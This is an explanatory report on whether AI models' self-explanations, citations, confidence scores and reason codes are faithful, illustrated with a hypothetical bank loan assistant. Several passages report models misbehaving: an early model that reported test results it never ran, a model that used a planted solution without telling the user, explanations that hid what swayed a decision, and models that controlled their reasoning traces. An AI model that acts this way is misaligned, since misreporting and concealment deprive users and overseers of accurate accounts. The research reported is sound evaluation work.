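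excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x′*) − *d*(*x*, *x\**)

Here *x* is the original case, *x′* is the model's proposal, *x\** is the nearest case that would have changed the prediction, and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the proposal was minimal.

When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one (97% of the time on the income task), but they changed more than necessary. OpenAI's o3's counterfactuals were all valid, with an average excess of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, validity on the income task fell to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of these proposals were exactly minimal.

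When Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that in 30 traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to predict its own behaviour. It wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Instructing the model to predict itself step by step raised validity on the house task only from 21% to 23%. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid proposals on the income task failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since the reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly.

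These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better, but the tasks were much simpler than a loan file, which may contain dozens of figures and a letter. The bank can find what would change the recommendation without asking the model. It can lower the monthly payments in steps of 50, run each version several times and report where the recommendation changes. The model's proposal is useful at most as a first guess for that search.

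### Whether a model can observe itself

Better models might overcome these failures, or the failures might reflect something a language model cannot do. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues for the second view, on the grounds that writing an explanation is another run of the model, with no special access to the run that produced the answer. The essay proposes calling the result an "exoplanation" to avoid suggesting that it comes from inside. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat the argument.

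The argument is strong against the assumption that a model must know why it answered as it did. It is weaker as a proof that a model never could know, because a later run in the same conversation can draw on internal values from the earlier text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the opposing view as the *privileged access hypothesis*, the idea that a model, with suitable prompting or training, can use information about its own processing that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, to which people seem to have such access because they can know they are hungry without watching themselves.

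An accurate self-description does not establish privileged access, because a well-informed outsider might give the same one. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first's behaviour from records of it. The first model predicted itself better than the second could. This is the best-known evidence for privileged access, but the ability came from special training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the model may have simulated its own answer to the hypothetical question, which does not require it to observe how it reaches answers.

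Other comparisons found the opposite. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar failure with "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed other models'.

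*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models learn to explain their own internal workings from fewer examples than other models need to learn to explain them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's own explanations help observers predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do.

### Changing the inside and asking about it

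In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection more directly. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a Claude model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before the added pattern had affected any text from which the model could have inferred this.

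With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have invented other details in their reports. The most capable models he tested did best, so later models may do better.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to having a model explain its own answer. He put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model said the word was intended. Its account therefore depended on its internal activity before the reply, but the claim that it had intended the word was false, since Lindsey had supplied it.

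Singh and colleagues doubt that such reports show a model monitoring itself. In the injection experiment, an altered state is always an unusual state, so a model that only detects something unusual would give the same reports. They added trials in which the prompt alone steered the model towards a concept, with no direct change to its internal state. Four open models often reported these as injections too. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Lindsey's models, so their findings weaken his interpretation but do not refute his results.

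Detecting an added thought about bread is very different from explaining a loan refusal. In a more relevant experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models could then report those weights accurately. An assistant might likewise report correctly that it usually gives debt more weight than savings. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored this knowledge during training. If so, they could report the weights without having observed any particular decision, whereas a loan applicant wants an explanation of one decision.

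### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Ordinary training does little to develop this ability. It rewards text that people find helpful and convincing, and there is no list of true explanations to train on. Two recent studies instead use the model's own behaviour to create a training signal for true explanations.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used simple tasks such as deciding whether a social media post is positive or negative. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the model's confidence fell. They treated the word that caused the largest fall as the "correct" explanation, and trained two models on 50,000 such examples per task and style of explanation. To test the result, they asked the model for the most important word, removed that word and checked whether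 the prediction changed.

For the larger model, with 13 billion weights, the share of explanations that passed on the social media task rose from 14% to 26%. This is fairly close to what the test allowed, because often no single word determines the prediction. Even the words that the researchers had picked by measurement changed the prediction in only about 30% of cases. When the model had to rewrite the post so that its prediction would change, the pass rate rose from 30% to 60%.

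Training a model to name important words on one task improved its explanations on other tasks, but by only 4 to 7 percentage points in the examples the researchers give. Models trained to blank out words or write counterfactuals struggled on new tasks. Surprisingly, training in one style of explanation often helped with other styles.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a reward. They added a random word or a biased remark, such as a teacher's opinion of the right answer, to a question. They then checked whether the addition changed the model's decision and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. The explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an addition that had changed the decision or left out one that had not. A model could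 not succeed by mentioning every addition, because only half the examples had additions that changed the decision.

Each model's score is the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For random words, scores rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. In a balanced test, a correlation of 0.54 means that at most 77% of explanations are right about the added word, compared with 50% by chance. Scores for biased remarks were higher, at 0.66 and 0.61, but these are less reliable because the paper prints the same two figures for a different training method.

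That other method taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision, and they became fairly good at it. But when asked to explain the decision itself, they often gave a generic reply that the word had no effect. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it, and a provider that tests only detection would miss this failure.

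The benefits of reinforcement learning extended to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. Llama3.1-8B, trained only on random words, scored 0.18 on biased remarks, but Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer, and training on biased remarks did not help with random words. This is a serious limitation for a bank, which cannot list in advance every feature of an application that might sway its assistant. The measurement is also flawed because Cheah and colleagues determined which additions mattered before training began, and the model's decisions may have shifted during training. Part of the gain could come from decisions changing to fit the explanations.

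*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports more promising transfer. The researchers trained two small models to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and the models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour. Each did this as well as the other model predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour. This is useful to a bank or an auditor because it suggests that a separate model could learn to explain the assistant, although it would need many records of how the assistant responds when someone changes an application.

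## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

Suppose the assistant recommends refusing the loan because debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income. A loan officer who believes this explanation would expect the assistant to recommend approving the same application if the payments were 900 a month instead of 1,350, and to recommend refusing it again if only the covering letter changed. If the assistant does the opposite both times, its explanation has misled the officer. Testers can discover this by changing the application and comparing the recommendations, without looking inside the model.

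*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour on related inputs. Mayne and colleagues based a measure of faithfulness on it in the 2026 study that found self-explanations more informative than other models' explanations. They hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

### How the test works

In the loan case, the test would have four steps:

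1. The model under test reads an application and produces a recommendation and an explanation.
2. The tester chooses a second application that differs slightly from the first.
3. Another AI model, the predictor, sees both applications and the first recommendation, and predicts the second recommendation. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model under test reads the second application, and the tester checks both predictions against its answer.

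The tester repeats this for many pairs and works out how often the predictor was right with and without explanations. The difference between the two is hard to compare across models, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

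NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the predictor achieved 30% of the possible improvement in accuracy. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. The score becomes unstable when prediction is easy. If the predictor is right 98% of the time without explanations, one extra percentage point raises NSG by 0.5.

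If the second case differs too much from the first, an observer needs to know things that no explanation of the first answer would contain. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving both weights. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know how much it thinks a dollar bill weighs.

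### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Every question had two possible answers. In six of the datasets, the models judged whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would take out a term deposit. In the seventh, Moral Machines, they chose which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

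In the other six datasets, the second case was another record from the same table that differed from the first in at most two features. The researchers averaged the results of five predictor models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table lists ten of the models, and its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

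| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
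| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models scored worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not reliably better. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest. Longer reasoning made little difference. NSG does not measure whether the model's answers are right. GPT-5.2 answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly on the six datasets that have correct answers, yet its explanations scored fourth best.

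Averages hide large differences between tasks. Across all models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where predictors did worse with its explanations than without them. A bank could not learn from the overall score alone which kind of task its own resembled.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanations written for users with the reasoning traces. The explanations predicted behaviour better, perhaps because the traces were more than five times as long and the useful part was harder to find. In Young's planted-cue tests, however, the traces were more revealing than the final answers. A bank may therefore still need the trace to spot a particular influence, even if the explanation is a better guide to what the assistant usually does.

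### Borrowed explanations do almost as well

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. The predictors in this study predicted too many changes in the model's answer, and almost any sensible text might have corrected that. When the model under test gave the same answer to both cases, predictors without an explanation wrongly forecast a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time.

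To test whether any plausible explanation would work equally well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored slightly higher in every family, by between 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5). The researchers infer that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making.

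In the first of two cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired saleswoman would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Sonnet 4.5's on her low pay and junior post, given her age and degree. In the second case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' second answers right when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and both wrong when they read the other model's.

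Such cases were the exception, however. In each family, borrowed explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the NSG of the models' own explanations. Different models may weigh the same facts in similar ways, so that one model's reasons are roughly true of another, or NSG may mostly reward a sensible discussion of the case. An NSG of 0.30 is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has reported its own reasons, because another model that never saw how the assistant worked might have scored 0.27. The difference in NSG between a model's own explanations and borrowed ones is better evidence, but it was small in every family.

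### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and 13% to 15% for the two smallest in the table. The label is a little harsh because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading.

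In one of the self-driving car dilemmas, the car could continue into a barrier and kill its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and abandoned it after the swap.

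In an example closer to lending, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a never-married white woman who worked as an executive manager earned over $50,000, mainly because of her occupation. Its explanation discussed the gender pay gap but did not mention race or marital status. When the record described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned less.

Each model answered each question only once, so chance could account for any single reversal in these examples. In the income case, two facts changed together, so we can't tell whether race, divorce or the combination mattered. Across the whole income dataset, changing race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing education or occupation did. In the cancer data, changing radiation therapy had the largest effect, making such explanations 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and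 colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding social bias. That is plausible for these datasets, but race could still have changed the result for some individuals.

### Whether the older tests still work

One argument for NSG is that other tests become less informative as models improve. A planted-cue test yields information only when the model follows the cue. If a better model ignores a professor's wrong opinion, the tester cannot learn whether it would have admitted being influenced by that opinion. Tests that look for errors in a model's written reasoning have the same problem, because better models make fewer errors. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". NSG avoids it because a model should always change its answer when the relevant facts change enough.

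Anthropic acknowledged in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety testing report published with that model, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It explained that its best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models. It still expected the model's reasoning traces to be reasonably faithful, because reviewers had read a large sample from late in training and found none that clearly misled about what the model did next. Although Anthropic was discussing reasoning traces rather than explanations for users, a provider that cannot measure whether reasoning traces are faithful has little basis for promising that its explanations to users are.

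A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, had no section on reasoning faithfulness. Anthropic instead studied the model's intentions "without relying on the faithfulness of its thinking", using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into text. In one coding session, an early version of the model reported results from test runs it had never carried out, and the tool's output described those results as invented. Anthropic also tested whether the model could control its trace on request, for example by not mentioning a certain word. It did this better than most earlier Claude models, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Neither test produces a score for how faithful the explanations are.

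The same document gives a reason to think planted-cue tests can still work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks with a ready-made solution somewhere in the files, and 70.1% of the time the model used it without telling the user. Anthropic classifies this as a test of honesty, but the design is much like that of a planted-cue test, and the model used the cue often enough to test whether it would disclose it. Dhoot and colleagues also found in October 2026 that GPT-5.5 often followed plain cues without mentioning them. Better models may ignore a stranger's wrong answer, but they still have reason to use a cue that helps them finish the task. The problem Mayne and colleagues describe is therefore real for some cues, but it is not inevitable for all of them, contrary to what they suggest.

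### Other ways to measure faithfulness

Several other tests also compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but they change different things and count different results as success.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts in the explanation's favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Adds a hint that changes the answer | It mentions the hint | No result if the model ignores the hint |
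| Word deletion | Removes the words that the explanation cites | The answer changes | The model may guess what is missing |
| Single-concept change | Changes one fact at a time | It cites the facts that change the answer | Misses combinations and can create impossible cases |
| Consistency check | Compares which parts of the input influence the answer and the explanation | The same parts influence both | A shared influence doesn't make the explanation true |
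| NSG | Asks a predictor about similar cases | Predictions improve | Depends on the cases and the predictor |

The simplest test is word deletion, which Doi and colleagues used to check the models they had trained. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may rely on general knowledge when the input lacks necessary information. A model may still be able to classify a text as positive or negative after every word that expresses feeling has been deleted. An unchanged answer could then mean that the explanation was false or that the model inferred what was missing.

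Changing one concept at a time keeps the input complete. In a method by Matton and colleagues (2025), a language model lists the concepts in a question and the values each could take, and the tester changes them one by one. When Mayne and colleagues tried this on their own data, it produced implausible cases, including an executive earning under $3,000 a month and a woman in her thirties who had gone through the menopause at 40 or later. The method also cannot show how facts interact, as when high debts matter only if income is low. It is still the better test for a single suspected influence, such as the letter's English.

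A consistency check by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) measures how strongly each part of the input influences the answer and how strongly it influences the explanation, then compares the two. The check assumes that these influences match when an explanation is faithful, but they could also match by accident. For example, the word "debt" might make the assistant more likely to refuse and separately prompt it to write a stock sentence about affordability.

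These measures give conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues (2025), who insert single words into the input, found that faithfulness rose with size. Parcalabescu and Frank had mixed results, Matton and colleagues found that it fell, and NSG rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. The studies used different models and questions, so differences between the measures may not fully explain the conflict. Matton and colleagues did agree with Mayne and colleagues that explanations were less faithful on ethical questions. Anyone choosing a measure for a legal requirement would want to see several of them run on the same models and questions, because a provider could otherwise pick the one that scored its model highest.

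The same kind of test can support different claims. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also compared predictions made with and without explanations and found that explanations helped. They used both human and AI predictors, and they present simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are. Claiming that explanations are useful is more modest than claiming that they are faithful, and it fits the evidence from borrowed explanations better.

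### Randomness, wording and unnatural inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. The tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020: that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning is similar, and that each part of an input contributes independently to the result. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss simulatability, but their objections can also be raised against NSG, though some are weaker there than others.

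Their first objection is that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If the assistant approves the second application by chance, the predictor is wrong even if the explanation was true. The main NSG score counts this against the explanation, because each model answers each case only once. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for two models by running each one many times and scoring an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. Qwen3-32B could have reached at most 77.8% but scored 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall for each model.

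A test with one answer per case also cannot show whether a model is right to say its choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2 gave that explanation in one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, and it may have been faithful. A bank would meet this problem in borderline applications, where the most accurate explanation might be that the decision could have gone either way. Testers could fix it by running each case many times and asking predictors for probabilities.

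Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that tiny changes in wording, such as a missing comma, can change a model's answer. NSG only partly addresses this. Mayne and colleagues wrote each case from a template, so little changed between two cases apart from the facts. They also tried three versions of the instructions on three datasets, describing Qwen3-32B as, for example, a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, and NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. This suggests that the job title in the instructions matters little, but the test does not cover the variety of letters that real applicants write. The models also had to give an explanation with every answer. Since asking for an explanation can itself change a decision, the results may not hold for an assistant that explains itself only when an applicant complains.

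NSG relies less on unnatural inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that altered text can make a model refuse to answer, and that AI-written text may contain patterns that other models pick up. Pairing existing records avoids most of these problems. It also avoids assuming that each fact counts separately, since two facts can change at once. But not all the pairs are natural, because a program generated the self-driving car dilemmas and the employee dataset is synthetic. Models may also recognise well-known public data. In four cases, Gemini 3 Pro remarked that a question seemed to come from the diabetes dataset. Such remarks were very rare, but a model could recognise the data without saying so in writing.

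### From tables to loan applications

NSG can only detect an influence that varies between the paired cases. Suppose a provider tests the bank's assistant on applications that differ in income, debts and savings but all include the same well-written letter. Explanations that cite debts could score very well, even if a letter in halting English would have changed half the recommendations. The researchers also sorted numbers into bands, such as ages 40 to 50. If a tester did the same with debt payments, 1,300 and 1,350 might count as equal, although the difference could decide an application.

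The score also depends on the predictor. Qwen3-32B was right 65.0% of the time without explanations and 76.9% with them, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, went from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%, though it judged fewer pairs. The five predictors produced largely the same ranking of models by explanation quality, so NSG is more dependable for ranking models than as an absolute figure, which a pass mark would require.

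This kind of test is harder to apply to prose than to tables. Mayne and colleagues tried NSG on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which uses short written scenarios to test for social stereotypes, and had a language model write the second case in each pair. Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B 2.9%, compared with about 35% for each on the main datasets. The scores may be low because of the subject, since scores on the moral dilemmas were similar, or because the cases were prose instead of tables. The model still only had to pick one of three answers, but the bank's assistant might also summarise the applicant's finances or suggest conditions for a smaller loan. To test those outputs, a predictor would have to forecast whole paragraphs, and someone would have to decide which differences between two paragraphs count as a wrong prediction.

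## Citations, confidence scores, reason codes and logs

Explanations in prose are hard to test, so a regulator might ask for data instead. *Structured metadata* consists of machine-readable fields attached to an output, such as sources, a confidence score, a reason code and the model version. Software can reject any record that lacks one of these fields. The bank's assistant might attach the following to its recommendation to refuse the loan.

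| Field | Loan record | What usually writes it | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Lending policy, section 4 | The model | That the document exists and, less reliably, that it supports the sentence |
| Confidence | 90% | The model | That the number is in range and, given many cases with known answers, that such numbers are accurate on average |
| Reason code | R01, debt payments too high | The model | That the code is on the list and fits the applicant's figures |
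| Log | Model version, instructions, documents, time | The software around the model | That the record is complete and nobody has altered it |

A reason code that the model picks is still a self-explanation, even though it is stored in a data field. A log entry is better evidence because ordinary software writes it as events happen. The AI Act's machine-readable marks on AI-generated content do not give reasons.

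### Citations that exist and citations that support

Most assistants that cite documents use *retrieval-augmented generation*. Search software finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes an answer that cites them. Readers usually assume that a cited source exists, that it supports the sentence and that the model relied on it.

A simple program can check that a source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not load. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, because an archive of old web pages had no copy of them. When the researchers gave three models a link checker, dead links fell from 16.0% to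 0.6% in GPT-5.1's answers and from 6.1% to 0.1% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because websites block automated visitors. A bank has an easier task, since its assistant should cite only documents from the bank's own library.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a judgement about meaning, which testers usually leave to another language model. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the attached claims only 47.7% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8%. Allowing more searching, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, reduced support from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may somewhat understate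 support, because the researchers' software treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it.

The most recent measurements of a deployed product concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied overviews for health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the citations supported only 56.7% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

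The two studies used different questions and different checkers, so the gap between their results does not show that the product got worse. In a sample of 100 statements, Agnoli and colleagues' checker agreed with people on 81% of its judgements and mostly erred by missing support that was there, which their estimate corrects for.

A claim that its cited page supports can still be wrong if the page is unreliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

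### Citations the model did not rely on

A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. Anyone who checks the citation will find the fact there, but the passage did not produce the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) called this *post-rationalisation* and argued that a citation is faithful only if the source supports the statement and helped cause it.

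Researchers tested Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, for post-rationalisation. They copied a few words from one of its answers into a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when they had chosen it at random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

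That last figure means little, because the model was already citing those passages before anyone changed them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) make this point in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and repeat the experiment with a control. They found that a much smaller model cited relevant passages it had previously left uncited in 9% to 15% of cases on Wikipedia-based questions and 3% on other web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. Three versions of the model with extra training that rewarded correct answers were no more faithful.

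These experiments show that matching words can attract a citation, but they do not show where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this more directly. They replaced a detail, such as a date, with a false one wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages, then asked the question again. If the model still gave the original detail, it was probably answering from memory. Across six small open models, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of these answers still carried a citation, even though the original detail had been replaced in every passage that contained it.

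The method creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that ordinary questions lack. One model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was off by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. Some models may therefore rely on a passage until it looks wrong.

Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This explanation fits ordinary use well, where a support check cannot, even in principle, separate these answers from ones based on the cited passage. But in the experiment the cited passage contradicted the answer, so the checkers had also missed a plain mismatch.

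van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation for unfaithful citations. In one small model, the decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model may make that decision alongside the answer, without basing it on how it reached the answer.

The bank can adapt Abbas and colleagues' method. Suppose the assistant cites a policy that limits debt payments to 40% of income. The bank can change the limit to 50% in the copy the assistant reads and rerun the application several times. If the assistant keeps recommending refusal because the debts exceed the limit, the cited passage probably did not determine the recommendation.

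### What a confidence of 90% means

A confidence score is meant to show how likely an output is to be right. The model can write the score itself, or software can calculate it from token probabilities or from how often repeated runs agree.

A system is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it marks 90% are correct. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers marked 90% and finds that 72 are right. The system is overconfident at that level by 18 percentage points. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages such gaps over all levels of confidence, weighted by the number of answers at each. If the system also marked 100 answers 60%, and 57 of those were right, then:

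ECE = (100/200) × |0.90 − 0.72| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.57| = 0.105

A confidence score can have a perfect ECE of zero and still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the bank's assistant is right 72% of the time and always writes 72%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the loan officer cannot tell which recommendations to check.

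Many researchers therefore also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The 100 answers marked 90% have a Brier score of 0.234, which would have been 0.202 if the system had marked them 72%.

Current models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been at the scene, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing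 at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

Among newer models, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Both values are low, but each model got fewer than ten questions wrong, so the estimates are rough. When the researchers reworded the request for a confidence score without changing the answer, the scores for between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a bank sent every recommendation below 80% to a senior officer, the wording of the request would partly determine which applicants got a second review. Agreement between repeated runs was a weaker guide, since three further runs all repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors.

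A model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be well calibrated on loan decisions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds that overconfidence depends on the task, and in its worst results stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Training can improve calibration a great deal. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut one model's expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy hardly changed.

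To check calibration on loans, the bank must first decide what counts as a right recommendation. If it means following the lending policy, experienced officers can mark a sample of recommendations. But if it depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, the bank will never find out for the people it refuses.

Even a well-calibrated score would not show the applicant whether the debts or the letter mattered. The score also may not accurately reflect the model's own uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have an internal signal of their accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state.

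### Reason codes

Lenders used reason codes long before language models. With a scorecard, software can work out which factors lost the applicant the most points and report the matching codes, so the codes follow from the calculation. The bank's assistant generates a code the same way it generates any other text, so the code may not reflect what produced the decision.

Suppose the bank gives it four codes to choose from:

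- R01: debt payments too high for income
- R02: income too low
- R03: employment history too short
- R04: information missing

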